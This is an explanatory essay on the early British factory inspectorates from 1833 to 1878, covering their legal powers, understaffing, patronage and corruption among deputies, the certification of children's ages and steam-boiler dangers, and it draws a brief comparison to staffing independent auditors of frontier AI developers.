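# What the early factory inspectorates teach about staffing and empowering AI inspectors

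## What did the Factory Act of 1833 set up?

The Factory Act of 1833 was a British law that limited how long children could work in textile mills and created four salaried inspectors of factories to enforce the limits. Each inspector ran his own district and answered to the Home Secretary, the minister for domestic affairs. Parliament had been passing laws on mill children since 1802, but it had left enforcement to local people, and mill owners mostly ignored the laws. The inspectors' early history is relevant to governments deciding in 2026 who should examine the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and what powers those examiners should have.

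### Mills and children's hours

In a textile mill, a water wheel or steam engine turned long shafts that drove machines for spinning or weaving cotton, wool, flax or silk. Children worked around the machines. Piecers joined broken threads for an adult spinner, and scavengers crawled under the moving parts to sweep up waste cotton. Many early mills stood by remote streams where labour was scarce, so owners took pauper apprentices, children whom the parish bound to a master in return for their keep. Steam let owners build in towns. *A History of Factory Legislation* (Hutchins and Harrison, 1911) explains that owners could hire local children there without having to house and feed them.

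In an 1825 pamphlet summarised by Hutchins and Harrison, an anonymous investigator put the usual Manchester working day at fourteen hours and found that, three or four days a week, mills kept children in through their meal breaks to clean machinery. Competition helped to keep hours long. C. T. Thackrah, a doctor writing in 1831, described how one large manufacturer, pressed with orders, asked his workers to come back from dinner five minutes early. Other mills copied him, five minutes became ten, and in the end no single master could send his people home sooner without losing money. Thackrah thought that only a law could shorten the day.

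Opponents argued that a law for children would in effect be a law for everybody, because adults could not run the machines without the children. One opponent, the MP Hornby, told the Commons in 1825 that cutting children's work from twelve hours a day to eleven would cost the country £2.5 million a year in lost production.

Factory working conditions became a national issue around 1830. UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act* connects this with the campaigns for political reform and against slavery. Richard Oastler, a Yorkshire campaigner, wrote to the *Leeds Mercury* about "Yorkshire Slavery", and a "Ten-Hour Movement" demanded a shorter working day. In 1832 a Commons committee under the MP Michael Sadler collected extensive testimony about overwork and beatings. Manufacturers disliked its findings and pressed for a new inquiry in the factory districts. They got a royal commission, which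 to general surprise also recommended legislation.

### Why the Acts of 1802 and 1819 failed

The *Factory Act 1802* capped apprentices' work at twelve hours a day and phased out their night work. Magistrates, the unpaid local justices who tried minor offences, were responsible for enforcing it. Every midsummer the magistrates of each county had to name two visitors with no stake in the mills, normally one magistrate and one clergyman. A visitor could enter any mill during working hours and had to report on it to the county's magistrates. The Act provided no pay for this work. Owners who broke the rules risked a fine of between £2 and £5.

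Many counties did appoint visitors at first. But the historian Joanna Innes finds in *Origins of the Factory Acts* that appointments tailed off, those appointed rarely reported, and more and more owners failed to register their mills. The visitors were also often acquaintances of the owners, according to UK Parliament. Hutchins and Harrison judge them less harshly, writing that some made their rounds conscientiously, though as amateurs. One reported sixteen apprentices in a bedroom that he thought fit for eight, apparently without having measured it. More diligence would not have helped much, because the limit on hours protected only apprentices, and owners were replacing them with local children, over whose hours the visitors had no authority.

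The Act of 1819 did cover those children, though only in cotton mills. It barred children under nine from working and limited those under sixteen to twelve hours a day. Robert Owen, the mill owner who drafted the original bill, had wanted paid and qualified inspectors. Parliament removed them from the bill and relied on the magistrates again.

In May 1825 the MP John Cam Hobhouse told the Commons that there had been only two convictions under this Act. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he said this was because nobody had the power to make witnesses attend. Hobhouse was promoting a bill to amend the Act, so he had reason to stress its failure. But his opponent Philips, who wanted all such laws repealed, conceded in the same debate that mills had evaded it "in many respects".

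Even with that power, somebody had to come forward first. The law offered informers half of the fine, by then £10 to £20. Outsiders had no right to enter a mill, so only the workers could inform. Witnesses told Sadler's committee that a worker who did so could not find employment anywhere he was known. Many workers also had no wish to inform. In seventy Lancashire mills for which the royal commission had figures, adult workers rather than the owners employed about half of those under eighteen. A spinner who hired his own piecers gained from their long hours, as his master did.

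The magistrates also had conflicts of interest. Parliament acknowledged this in 1825, when it barred mill owners and their fathers and sons from hearing factory cases, and in 1831, when it extended the ban to their brothers.

By 1833 Lord Ashley had taken over the ten-hours campaign in Parliament from Sadler, who had lost his seat. Ashley wanted heavier fines, bigger rewards for informers and prison for a third offence. The royal commission saw that none of this would make workers complain against their own interest. It reasoned that limits on children's hours were "not directly conducive to the immediate interests either of masters or operatives", so the state would have to send its own officers. The idea came largely from manufacturers, chiefly those who wanted their rivals' hours cut to match their own. They had asked for officials living in each district, but the commission thought that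 too expensive and proposed travelling inspectors instead.

### What the Act required of mill owners

The *Factories Act 1833* applied to mills that used steam, water or other mechanical power to work cotton, wool, worsted, hemp, flax, tow, linen or silk. Lace factories were exempt. The Act covered the whole United Kingdom, which then included all of Ireland.

No mill except a silk mill could employ a child under nine. Children from nine to twelve could work up to nine hours a day and forty-eight a week. (UK Parliament's summary gives eight hours a day, which is the weekly limit spread over six days.) Parliament phased this rule in by age, and it covered twelve-year-olds only from 1836. Silk mills could work children under thirteen for ten hours a day. Young persons, aged thirteen to seventeen, could work twelve hours a day and sixty-nine a week. Nobody under eighteen could work between half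 past eight at night and half past five in the morning, apart from some allowances for mills that had lost time to drought, flood or breakdown.

These rules depended on knowing each child's age, but England had no general registration of births until 1837. The Act therefore required a surgeon or physician to examine each child and certify that it had "the ordinary strength and appearance" of a child of nine, and an inspector or magistrate to countersign the certificate. At first any local practitioner could certify a child. Later the inspectors chose the doctors, who were called certifying surgeons.

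Children on the forty-eight-hour week also had to attend school for two hours a day, six days a week, and bring the mill a schoolmaster's voucher every Monday to prove it. Inspectors could set up a school where there was none, but Parliament gave them no money for it.

An owner who broke the Act faced a fine of £1 to £20, which the court could reduce or waive if the offence was neither wilful nor grossly negligent. The court could impose only one fine per person per day for any one kind of offence, so an owner who overworked fifty children in a day faced the same single fine as one who overworked one child. If a manager or workman had broken the law without the owner's knowledge, the court was to convict him instead of the owner.

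### The inspectors and their deputies

On paper, the inspectors had strong powers. An inspector could enter any mill, and any school attached to it, whenever the mill was running, day or night. He could question anyone he found there, bring helpers he chose, summon witnesses and put them on oath, and imprison for up to two months any witness who refused to appear. That last power addressed Hobhouse's complaint of 1825.

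The inspectors could also make rules and orders that bound everyone subject to the Act. They could order a mill to keep a register of the children it employed and their hours. They could also copy any of the mill's registers and require the owner to send in whatever information they thought they needed.

The Act also let an inspector sit as a magistrate. He could hear a case, convict and set the fine, and the printed form for recording convictions allowed for those based on what an inspector had seen himself. There was no appeal except in cases of forgery. Hutchins and Harrison call this "a remarkable blending of judicial with executive authority". Inspectors kept these judicial powers until 1844.

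Ordinary magistrates also kept their power to try factory cases. The Act repealed the law of 1831, including its ban on mill owners and their close relatives hearing such cases, and did not replace the ban. Until Parliament restored it in 1844, a mill owner who was also a magistrate could lawfully try his neighbours for offences that he might be committing himself.

The inspectors held office at the Crown's pleasure, so ministers could dismiss them. Each had to keep minutes of his visits and report to the Home Secretary at least twice a year. All four had to meet twice a year to make their rules and practice as uniform as they could.

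Four inspectors were far too few. UK Parliament counts about 4,000 mills, or a thousand for each of them. An inspector who visited one mill every working day would have needed more than three years to visit all of his mills once. Deputies, whom the Home Secretary could appoint at an inspector's request, therefore did most of the visiting. Contemporaries called these deputies superintendents until 1844 and sub-inspectors afterwards.

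A superintendent could enter the schoolroom, the counting-house (the accounts office) and any other part of the mill "excepting such Part or Parts as may be used for manufacturing Processes". He could therefore read the register of children's hours but had no right to check it by entering the room where the children worked. He also could not try a case or compel a witness to speak, since the Act reserved those powers to inspectors and magistrates. Superintendents did most of the inspecting but had the least right of entry, which was probably the worst flaw in the design.

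### Later Acts

Parliament kept passing factory laws over the next forty-five years. Two terms recur in them. Under a relay system, a mill worked its children, young persons or women in staggered shifts, so nobody could tell how long any one of them had worked. Fencing meant putting guards around dangerous machinery and shafts. The *Factories Act 1844* changed the inspectors' own powers the most. The Acts that followed, which Hutchins and Harrison trace in detail, mainly changed what the inspectors had to check and where.

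| Act | What changed for inspection |
|---|---|
| 1844 | Inspectors lost the power to try cases and almost all power to make rules; sub-inspectors could now enter every part of a mill; inspectors appointed the certifying surgeons; fencing became a legal duty. |
| 1847 | Women and young persons gained a ten-hour limit, but mills could spread the ten hours between 5.30 a.m. and 8.30 p.m., so relays could hide overwork from inspectors. |
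| 1850 | Women and young persons could work only from 6 to 6 or from 7 to 7, which let inspectors check their hours by the clock. |
| 1853 | Children came under fixed hours too, and could no longer work before 6 a.m. or after 6 p.m. |
| 1867 | Two Acts extended regulation to many other factories and to workshops; local authorities had charge of the workshops and neglected them, and factory inspectors took over in 1871. |
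| 1878 | One Act replaced the earlier ones; inspectors enforced all of it, but needed written authority to enter a workplace that was also a home. |

### The AI terms and the comparison

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or how often it deceives its user. Developers run many evaluations on their own models. An audit is broader, and in it someone independent examines the developer's models, records and safety practices against a stated standard. An AI inspector is anyone, in a public or private body, whose job is to audit a frontier AI developer on behalf of people outside the company.

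In 1833, four inspectors in a new kind of post had to check thousands of mill owners. The owners had money and friends on the magistrates' bench, kept the registers the inspectors relied on, and knew far better than anyone in London how a mill ran and how its hours could be disguised. A public body auditing frontier AI developers would also start small, with little precedent, and face rich companies that understand their own models far better than the state does. The comparison is limited to the inspector's position, because cotton mills and AI companies have little in common as businesses, and anyone who got into a mill could see a tired child, while problems in an AI model may be harder to see.

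## Who became a factory inspector, and how were they paid, trained and kept honest?

The Whig government of 1833 filled the four inspectorships largely through personal connections. A member of the Short-Time Committee at Birstall in Yorkshire, one of the workers' groups campaigning for a shorter day, called Thomas Howell "a briefless lawyer", Robert Rickards "a broken down merchant" and Robert Saunders "a poor aristocrat", and dismissed Leonard Horner as merely somebody's friend. Cawood (2020) quotes these descriptions in *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration*, a study of the Factory Office, the inspectors' department. He describes Howell more kindly as a former judge and notes that Saunders was a Tory, so the Whigs did not give every post to their own side.

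Horner is the inspector historians know best. According to Martin's *Leonard Horner*, he was the son of a prosperous Edinburgh linen merchant. He spent about twenty-five years in trade, lost money as an underwriter at Lloyd's, and became a respected geologist in his spare time. In 1827 Whig friends made him Warden of the new University of London. He quarrelled with the professors, resigned in 1831 and moved to Bonn.

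In February 1833 he wrote to Lord Brougham, the Lord Chancellor, that he had heard of several coming government measures and hoped his friends in office would think him qualified to work on one. The government put him on the royal commission on factory children. In November Francis Jeffrey, an old Edinburgh friend who was now Scotland's chief law officer, offered him an inspectorship that the Home Secretary had let Jeffrey fill. *The Age*, a hostile newspaper, called the appointment "Brougham's last job".

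Horner began in Scotland, Ireland and the far north of England. Rickards, who had most of the industrial north, left in 1836. Horner then moved to Lancashire, the centre of the cotton trade, and James Stuart took over Scotland and Ireland. Eves, a former inspector, writes in his history *Two steps forward, one step back* that Rickards died of overwork, but Martin says he resigned through ill health, and Cawood also writes that he retired.

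Stuart was another of Brougham's Scottish protégés. He had killed Sir Alexander Boswell in a duel over a satirical newspaper article and was acquitted. According to the University of Toronto Libraries' *Stuart, James (1775 -1849)*, he was in financial trouble by 1828, gave up a post as a collector and sailed for America. He returned three years later, wrote a successful book about his travels and edited a newspaper, the *Courier*. The National Gallery's *James Stuart of Dunearn* says he "at last obtained a government job" in 1833, on the same royal commission as Horner. While an inspector, he also chaired an insurance company in London.

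### Horner and Stuart

Horner did not start out strict. In May 1833, while touring the Gloucestershire mills for the commission, he told his daughter that he had never seen more "rosy cheeked, well fed, well clothed children", and that any interference would do harm. In Scotland he prosecuted some owners but socialised with others, and critics accused him of favouring them.

He changed his mind in Lancashire. Cawood credits him with inspecting 596 mills in his first five weeks there and starting prosecutions against 114 owners. That is about twenty mills a working day, so the figure must include visits by his superintendents. By 1837 he was telling the economist Nassau Senior that very many mill owners "care not a straw for the children" and that only the law could control them.

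Stuart preferred to give offenders private warnings, or "remonstrances". He arranged meetings at the Factory Office when the stricter Horner was absent, so that the others would settle possible breaches leniently, and he lobbied two Home Secretaries to reduce fines that other inspectors had won in court. He publicly defended the right of mill owners to work children in relays, which Horner opposed. Cawood reports frequent suggestions that Stuart was open to bribery or social influence, and Martin calls him "lax and possibly corrupt". Both document his leniency, but neither cites evidence of a payment, and he could as easily have been lenient out of conviction or friendship as for money.

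The two men also differed less than their reputations imply. Horner went to court mainly over working hours, and usually after persuasion had failed or an owner had broken a promise. He relied on personal influence to deal with missing notices and faulty age certificates. Martin attributes this partly to loopholes in the law and magistrates' willingness to use them.

In the early years all four inspectors dined and stayed with mill owners and borrowed their carriages, and many workers took this as proof that the inspectors were on the owners' side. Horner regularly breakfasted or dined with the leading manufacturers on his tours and sometimes slept at their houses, but he still prosecuted men he knew. He took the Ashworth company of Bolton to court in 1837, although he and Henry Ashworth both belonged to the Manchester Statistical Society. A year earlier Ashworth had told the reformer Edwin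 Chadwick that Horner was fair, and that when it came to fines "even the most respectable do not escape".

Horner and Stuart had the same patron, the same salary and much the same temptations, yet they behaved very differently. Cawood points to Horner's nonconformist home and his education under the Edinburgh philosopher Dugald Stewart. But Stewart also taught Brougham, who later became hostile to Horner's efforts to enforce the Act, so Stewart's teaching cannot explain much. Money may be a better explanation. Horner always had a private income and left almost £18,000 when he died, whereas Stuart had a history of money troubles. Two men are too few to settle the matter. Cawood thinks chance or personal conscience determined whether a patron's appointee served the public or himself.

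Ministers could have dismissed Stuart at any time. None did, and he remained an inspector until he died in November 1849.

### Pay and workload

An inspector earned £1,000 a year, which Eves calls a handsome sum, but at first he had to pay for his own travel and lodging out of it. He could save money by dining and sleeping at a mill owner's house, so the government had, probably unintentionally, given inspectors a reason to accept hospitality from the people they inspected. Inspectors even struggled to get stationery, and Horner went to a printer himself to have registers made for recording children's hours.

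Superintendents started on £250. Sub-inspectors were paid £300 until March 1864, with £350 for the six most senior, according to Hansard for that month. Hansard for June 1863 records that both the chief inspectors and a group of manufacturers had petitioned for an increase. The debate does not explain why the manufacturers supported it, but owners who obeyed the law had good reason to want officials who could catch competitors who broke it, as some had argued before the 1833 Act.

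The Treasury agreed to five salary classes for sub-inspectors, rising in steps of £50 from £300 to £500. According to Hansard for April 1864, a sub-inspector needed thirty years' service to reach the top class, and only two of the twenty could be in it at once. The change added £600 a year to the government's estimates, an average of £30 per man. The allowance for a night away from home stayed at twelve shillings. When Colonel Edwards, an MP, suggested that other departments paid fifteen shillings or even a pound, the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, replied that inspectors of mines also got twelve.

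Later governments were less generous to new recruits. Hansard reports that in 1893 an Irish MP named Field complained that newly appointed under-inspectors earned £100 a year, without personal expenses, for work that had paid their predecessors £200 to £300. He warned that such a low salary might tempt them to take bribes.

The inspectorate was also very small. Martin counts eight deputies in 1833, who with the four inspectors made twelve officials for about 4,000 mills. That is roughly 333 mills each, or a little over a year's work at one mill a day. Eves gives a lower starting figure of just over 3,000 factories, from a list based on tax surveyors' information, which would be about 250 each. Both averages understate the shortage, because the eight deputies could not enter the workrooms.

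The districts were large too. Horner's *Inspectors of Factories*, a January 1839 report to the Home Secretary, lists Manchester and seventeen other places he had visited in the previous three months. He had four superintendents at the time.

The number of deputies rose to 15 in 1845, 20 in 1864, 35 in 1868 and 55 in 1878, but Parliament was also bringing many more workplaces under the law. Martin judges that there were never enough deputies. When Horner retired in 1859, the Home Office divided his district between two other inspectors instead of replacing him. Marx noted in *The State of British Manufacturing Industry*, two newspaper articles from 1860, that one of them, Alexander Redgrave, now had 3,075 factories and printworks. That is about as many as Eves gives for the whole country in 1833.

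### Misconduct by deputies

Most of the known misconduct comes from the 1830s. Horner had five superintendents by December 1836, and Cawood thinks it likely that the Home Secretary picked many of them through patronage. One, John Heathcote, was slow to hand over the fines from a case against Rylands' mills. Another, Charles Trimmer, appeared to be pocketing fines from a case in Macclesfield. Both received official cautions in 1837 for refusing to carry out Horner's instructions. Trimmer still kept his post for another ten years, then lost it after a conviction for assault.

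Daniel Webster, a superintendent in Saunders's district, was notorious for favouritism and corruption. He twice persuaded the Home Secretary to transfer him to another region. In 1839 he came under Horner, and within a year his superiors found that he had taken money from mill owners and declared him unfit to serve because of his "pecuniary obligations". Lord John Russell, then Home Secretary, replaced him with William Miles, who did no work and claimed two weeks' wages when he was dismissed. Russell finally accepted Woods, whom Horner had wanted in the first place.

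In each of these cases Horner or Saunders had to answer for a deputy he could not easily remove. Webster's transfers were the worst result, because they moved a corrupt official on to mill owners and colleagues who did not know him.

Horner's first remedy was to issue his superintendents with detailed written instructions, in August 1837. Superintendents were never to claim or accept any part of a fine, "for any purpose whatever", and they were to let people know that they gained nothing from a prosecution. The second point mattered because earlier Acts had rewarded informers with half of the fine. An owner could therefore plausibly tell the magistrates that a superintendent was prosecuting for profit, and this was true of any superintendent who did keep some of the money.

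Paying deputies properly took longer. Horner spent years asking the Home Office to cover his deputies' expenses. In 1844 the Home Secretary, Sir James Graham, agreed to repay travel at fixed mileage rates and to allow twelve shillings for a night away. By 1850 the inspectors had secured government pensions for themselves and their deputies. A pension gave an official something to lose if his superiors caught him taking bribes, but it could also keep him at work too long. Horner put off retirement by about two years because he thought the pension too small, and then left on £550 a year, aged 74.

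Promotion gave deputies another reason to do the job well. The inspectors raised sub-inspectors who had shown "zeal and merits" to a higher salary and the title of senior sub-inspector, and the best could now become inspectors. Redgrave joined as chief clerk on £150 in 1844, became a sub-inspector in 1847 and became an inspector in 1852, when Saunders died. Robert Baker, one of Horner's superintendents from the 1830s, became an inspector when Howell died in 1858.

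Ministers kept the power of dismissal until the end of Horner's career. In 1859 he discovered that a sub-inspector called Graham was corrupt and demanded his resignation without first asking the Home Office to deal with him. This angered both men who served as Home Secretary that year. Cawood thinks Horner set a precedent that let inspectors remove dishonest subordinates without political interference, while Martin treats the episode as an example of Horner's high-handedness. Both readings are reasonable. The power to remove subordinates was useful because Horner was honest, but an inspector like Stuart could have used it against a deputy who prosecuted too many mill owners.

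Cawood mentions far fewer corrupt deputies after the 1830s, which suggests that the remedies helped, though successful bribes leave few records. The inspectors introduced better pay, expenses, pensions and selection over the same period, so it is hard to tell which made the difference.

All of these measures dealt with deputies. The main check on an inspector, apart from the Home Secretary, was publicity. The government published the inspectors' reports twice a year and almost every newspaper covered them, so outsiders could see what each man said he was doing. Successive Home Secretaries objected when Horner used his reports to expose evasion. Publicity was not enough to check Stuart, because the ministers who had to act on complaints about him were often reluctant to enforce the law themselves.

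### How deputies learned the work

Neither Cawood nor Martin describes any formal training. The government seems to have expected new officials to work out the job for themselves. Hugh Tremenheere, appointed to inspect mines in 1841, recalled that he received "no formal instructions" and was left to take his own course.

Factory deputies had more guidance. They had Horner's instructions of 1837 and later the *Factories Act 1844*, which Horner had drafted and which turned many of the inspectors' working rules into law. The Act also provided a central office in London to keep records of proceedings. Redgrave spent three years there as chief clerk, which must have taught him a good deal about how the districts worked before he inspected any mill.

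Otherwise deputies learned on the job, supervised by an inspector. Horner watched his closely, left them few important decisions and alone decided when to prosecute. Martin says he took more trouble to explain the law to masters and workers than to his sub-inspectors, whom he treated "as subordinates rather than partners". Close control was a sensible precaution while the Home Office was sending him men like Webster and Miles, but it also meant that an able deputy could spend years in the job without deciding on a prosecution.

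### Entry tests and the case against factory experience

Until 1853 a sub-inspector needed a patron to nominate him. By 1856, when the new Civil Service Commission surveyed how departments recruited, the Factory Office had some of the most demanding entry tests in government. It examined candidates in ten of the twelve subjects on the Commission's list, and only four departments required so many. The Home Office itself had "nothing yet fixed". The Factory Office did not require "good moral character", as some departments did. Cawood suspects that this vague phrase could be used to hide favouritism. The requirement would probably not have kept Webster out, since a patron could have vouched for his character.

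The Commissioners wanted to add a test of legal knowledge, but the inspectors refused, arguing that it might restrict the choice to "gentlemen who have been educated for the legal profession". Legal knowledge would have helped sub-inspectors, who gathered the evidence for prosecutions under a complicated law. Magistrates often dismissed charges on technical grounds, including three of those against the Ashworths in 1837. But the inspectors were probably right to prefer a wider choice of candidates, because a capable recruit could learn the Factory Acts after he was appointed. Horner, a merchant and geologist, had learned them well enough to draft one.

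Their other opinion about recruits is harder to defend. The Commission's 1856 report includes the statement that people "already familiar with the factory system" had made the worst sub-inspectors. The obvious argument for this is that a former mill manager might be friends with the owners he inspected, owe them money or hope to work for them. A former spinner might have old grievances, or might sympathise with workmates whose wages depended on children's long hours.

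Cawood gives no names or numbers for the claim, however, and his own worst cases do not support it. He does not indicate that Trimmer, Heathcote, Webster or Miles had ever worked in a mill. Webster's problem was money, and Miles's was idleness. Several of these men got their posts through a minister's patronage, so the Factory Office had at least as much reason to blame how it got its deputies as their knowledge of factories.

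The inspectors also had motives for holding this view whether or not it was true. They moved in the same social circles as ministers and leading manufacturers, and their objection to the law test shows that they expected to recruit gentlemen. Ruling out people who knew mills from the inside would have excluded most of the working men who might have applied. The inspectors also had a political motive. In 1855 an association of mill owners had petitioned to have Horner removed, accusing him of vindictiveness. Inspectors under that kind of attack would naturally prefer deputies whom neither owners nor workers could accuse of taking sides.

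The claim is therefore best read as a warning about divided loyalties, and it is poor evidence that knowing the trade made a man a worse inspector. Not everyone accepted the claim. In 1886, according to Hansard, the Bradford MP Byron Reed asked the Home Secretary to appoint working men if he enlarged the inspectorate.

### Four districts with nobody in charge

The inspectors had no chief until 1878. They valued this independence, and in the early 1840s they opposed proposals to centralise the department. As a result, enforcement depended on where a mill was. In the late 1840s an owner who used relays could expect prosecution from Horner in Lancashire but support from Stuart in Scotland.

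For a long time Horner held the system together informally. Home Secretaries consulted him first, and in an 1842 letter Graham called him "the Inspector-General of Factories", a post that did not exist. Stuart resented this. The inspectors sat in alphabetical order at their meetings, which gave Horner the first seat, until Stuart proposed a change in 1848 and got the first seat himself when they drew lots.

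After Stuart's death the other inspectors recommended Captain John Kincaid, a veteran of Waterloo who had done well as an inspector of prisons, and Grey appointed him. This was better than the appointments of 1833, but it did not change the structure. Within a month of Horner's retirement in 1859, Kincaid, Redgrave and Baker proposed that factories should stop reporting minor accidents. Horner had expressly opposed this, and Cawood thinks they only wanted to save paperwork.

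By 1864 only Redgrave and Baker were left as inspectors, and each managed far more deputies than his predecessors had. The table's figures for deputies come from Martin.

| Year | Inspectors | Deputies | Deputies per inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1833 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 1845 | 4 | 15 | about 4 |
| 1864 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 1868 | 2 | 35 | about 18 |

An inspector with two deputies could reasonably take every important decision himself, but one with eighteen needed to delegate, and the first inspectors had left no tradition of doing so. Redgrave and Baker also disliked each other and fought over which of them was senior. They were legally equal, so only the Home Secretary could overrule either of them. In 1868 a Home Office inquiry found "great quarrelling and disorganisation in the office" and censured both men.

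They stayed in their posts for another decade. In 1876 a Royal Commission on the Factory Acts strongly criticised the separate inspectorships and the frustration and inefficiency caused by inspectors' reluctance to delegate, and recommended a single chief inspector. Martin suggests that reform came so late partly because Horner had made an unworkable arrangement work for a quarter of a century, so ministers had seen no urgent need to replace it.

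Redgrave became chief inspector when Baker retired in 1878. Cawood credits him with administrative reforms that eventually made the department much more efficient, but suspects he cared more about building up his department than about protecting workers. The trade unions distrusted him as a "masters' man" with a powerful patron. In 1855, while Horner was still prosecuting owners in Lancashire, Redgrave had asked the Home Secretary to cancel fines on mill owners.

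## Where did the inspectorate get expert knowledge it lacked?

None of the four inspectors appointed in 1833 was a doctor or an engineer. Local surgeons supplied medical knowledge, which the inspectors needed at once because the law set a child's hours by age and few mill children could prove how old they were. As mills installed more powerful steam engines, someone also had to judge whether a boiler was about to burst, and private bodies inspected some of the boilers. The government began to hire its own specialists only in the 1890s.

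### Proving a child's age

Under the *Factories Act 1833*, a child had to go in person to get its certificate, and the doctor signed a form giving the child's name and its parents' names and address. An inspector or magistrate had to countersign within three months. If he refused, he had to give written reasons, and the parents could appeal to the local magistrates free of charge. To work the child for more than nine hours a day, a mill needed a second certificate, proving that the child had turned thirteen.

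A certificate that a child was thirteen was valuable because it freed the child from both school and the forty-eight-hour limit. A family whose twelve-year-old passed for thirteen could sell up to twenty-one more hours of work a week, and the mill got a child who could stay at the machine all day. Spinners who hired their own piecers gained in the same way as the owners. In a letter reprinted in Spartacus Educational's *Factory Inspectors*, James Harrison, a Preston doctor, told Horner that "the truth is rarely told" about age, because employers and parents both had good reasons to lie.

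Written records were little help in proving a child's age. Kirby (2014), in *Certifying Surgeons, Children's Ages and Physical Growth*, explains that parish registers were often unreliable because families might baptise a child long after its birth. Civil registration came too late for the first generation of factory children. In England and Wales, no nine-year-old could produce a reliable birth record before 1846, and in Scotland the age limits were not practical to enforce until the mid-1860s. Even in the new registers, registrars often left the child's name blank, and some invented births because the government paid them by the entry.

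The dentist Edwin Saunders (not the inspector Robert Saunders) collected examples of age fraud. A thirteen-year-old girl would go to the doctor under her ten-year-old sister's name, and the sister would then use the certificate. Parents dressed children to look older, and when doctors began to measure height, some stuffed cotton into their children's stockings to add an inch or so. A Manchester solicitor described a girl whom one mill refused for night work because her mother had given her age as under fifteen. Within a few months, another mill hired her with a certificate that she was over twenty-one. In *The Teeth a Test of Age*, Saunders thought that most frauds began with the parents, that overlookers (the mill's foremen) often went along with them, and that owners could hardly be expected to interfere.

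The penalties were weak. Parents risked a fine of twenty shillings, which the court could waive if they had not broken the law wilfully. Anyone who knowingly signed or used a false certificate could go to prison for two months, but a doctor could always say that the child had looked old enough to him.

The doctor also had reasons to be generous. The Act set no fee and let any local practitioner certify, so families could choose their doctor, and he depended on the neighbourhood for his other patients. According to Saunders, the official inquiry before the Act had foreseen this and recommended specially appointed doctors from outside the area. Parliament instead required a doctor from the child's own neighbourhood.

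### Height and teeth

Horner tried to give the surgeons a rule that was harder to get around. He told them not to pass a child as nine if it stood under 3 feet 10 inches without shoes, or as thirteen if it stood under about 4 feet 3 inches, unless the child was unusually muscular. Harrison already used a similar scale of his own. In 1837 Horner also collected the heights of 16,402 children in northern factories, a very large number for the time.

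Although height was a poor guide to age, writing it on the certificate gave inspectors quite a good check on identity. An inspector who later found a much shorter child holding the certificate could tell that somebody else had gone to the doctor.

Saunders complained that Horner's height figures were far too low. He compared them with those of two other observers, who put the average nine-year-old at 4 feet or 4 feet 1 inch. The comparison is a little unfair, because Horner's instructions used his figure as a minimum, and a minimum set at the average would have turned away about half of all nine-year-olds. But the low minimum did let in many tall children of seven or eight, whom the Act was supposed to keep out.

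Horner also went further than the law allowed. He told surgeons they could certify a child they knew to be twelve as thirteen, provided the child was as strong and well grown as a thirteen-year-old. He thought the Act existed to protect the physically weak, so strength mattered more than age. The Act did use strength and appearance as the test for a child of nine, but the later certificate was supposed to prove the child's actual age.

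In March 1837 the Home Secretary, Lord John Russell, told the Commons that the government's lawyers had found against Horner's rule because it had surgeons judge age by strength and appearance alone and ignore other evidence. Russell had ordered Horner to comply, though Hansard records that he believed the rule came from a wish to prevent fraud. Martin finds that in 1852 Horner was still telling surgeons to go by appearance and to accept documents only in disputed cases, which she calls "probably quite illegitimate". By then English birth certificates could have settled many cases.

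The best alternative was to check the child's teeth. Saunders published his pamphlet, addressed to both Houses of Parliament, in 1837. He had examined 1,046 children in London schools and charitable institutions, 708 of them aged nine and 338 aged thirteen, and recorded which adult teeth had come through. Allowing for a tooth that was late on one side, he would have put 530 of the nine-year-olds (75 per cent) at nine, 126 at eight and a half, and 52 at eight. He would have correctly placed 294 of the thirteen-year-olds (87 per cent). Height was a much less reliable guide. Two boys of eight at the Foundling Hospital differed by five and a half inches, and the taller one was three months younger.

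These results were promising, and parents could not falsify a child's teeth. But Saunders tested only children who were supposed to be nine or thirteen. He showed that his method would rarely exclude children from work they were old enough to do, but not how often it would pass children of eight or twelve as older, which was the mistake parents and owners wanted. Horner conceded that teeth might show age better than height did, but objected that they were no evidence of strength. Martin says that Horner experimented with both teeth and height.

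### Who appointed the surgeons

Better measurements were of limited use while a family could try another doctor. The *Factories Act 1844* let each inspector appoint certifying surgeons for particular mills or districts, set rules for them, and dismiss them. Owners and surgeons could appeal to the Home Secretary. A surgeon could not hold the post if he occupied a factory or had a financial interest in one. An appointed surgeon's certificate no longer needed a second signature. Inspectors and sub-inspectors could take the surgeon into a mill with them to examine children at their machines.

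This was an improvement, because a careless surgeon now risked losing the appointment and the inspector had one man in each district to hold responsible. But it also made the surgeon less independent of the inspector, which mattered when the inspector was wrong. Horner could dismiss his surgeons, so they would have found it hard to reject his views on strength and age.

The Act also still allowed any qualified doctor, not just the appointed surgeon, to certify a child if a magistrate countersigned. The magistrate could not be a mill owner or an owner's close relative, and he had to see the child and have proof of its identity, which made it riskier to send an older sister in the child's place. But the law did nothing to stop a surgeon who had no shares in a mill from having the owner's family as patients.

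Certificate offences were also hard to prove, which Martin gives as one reason Horner preferred persuasion in these cases. The *Factory and Workshop Act 1878* kept the surgeons, regulated their fees and had them issue certificates of fitness. That was probably a better use of doctors, who could judge a child's health far more reliably than its age.

### Steam boilers

The law gave the inspectors no authority over boilers. Early steam engines had rarely worked at more than 10 pounds per square inch. Newer ones exceeded 30, and many of the people who ran them had little idea of the danger. Some put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure. The inspector Robert Baker doubted that one engine man in ten understood the pressure he was working at, and he knew of a twelve-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

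These examples come from Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, which also lists the recorded explosions and deaths for each decade.

| Decade | Explosions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–09 | 2 | 3 |
| 1810–19 | 12 | 52 |
| 1820–29 | 13 | 28 |
| 1830–39 | 42 | 77 |
| 1840–49 | 104 | 209 |
| 1850–59 | 248 | 486 |
| 1860–69 | 483 | 710 |

The early figures are almost certainly too low, and part of the rise reflects better records and the spread of steam. But from about 1840, deaths grew faster than steam power. By the 1850s, boilers across all industries were killing more people than all accidents in the textile mills covered by the Factory Acts.

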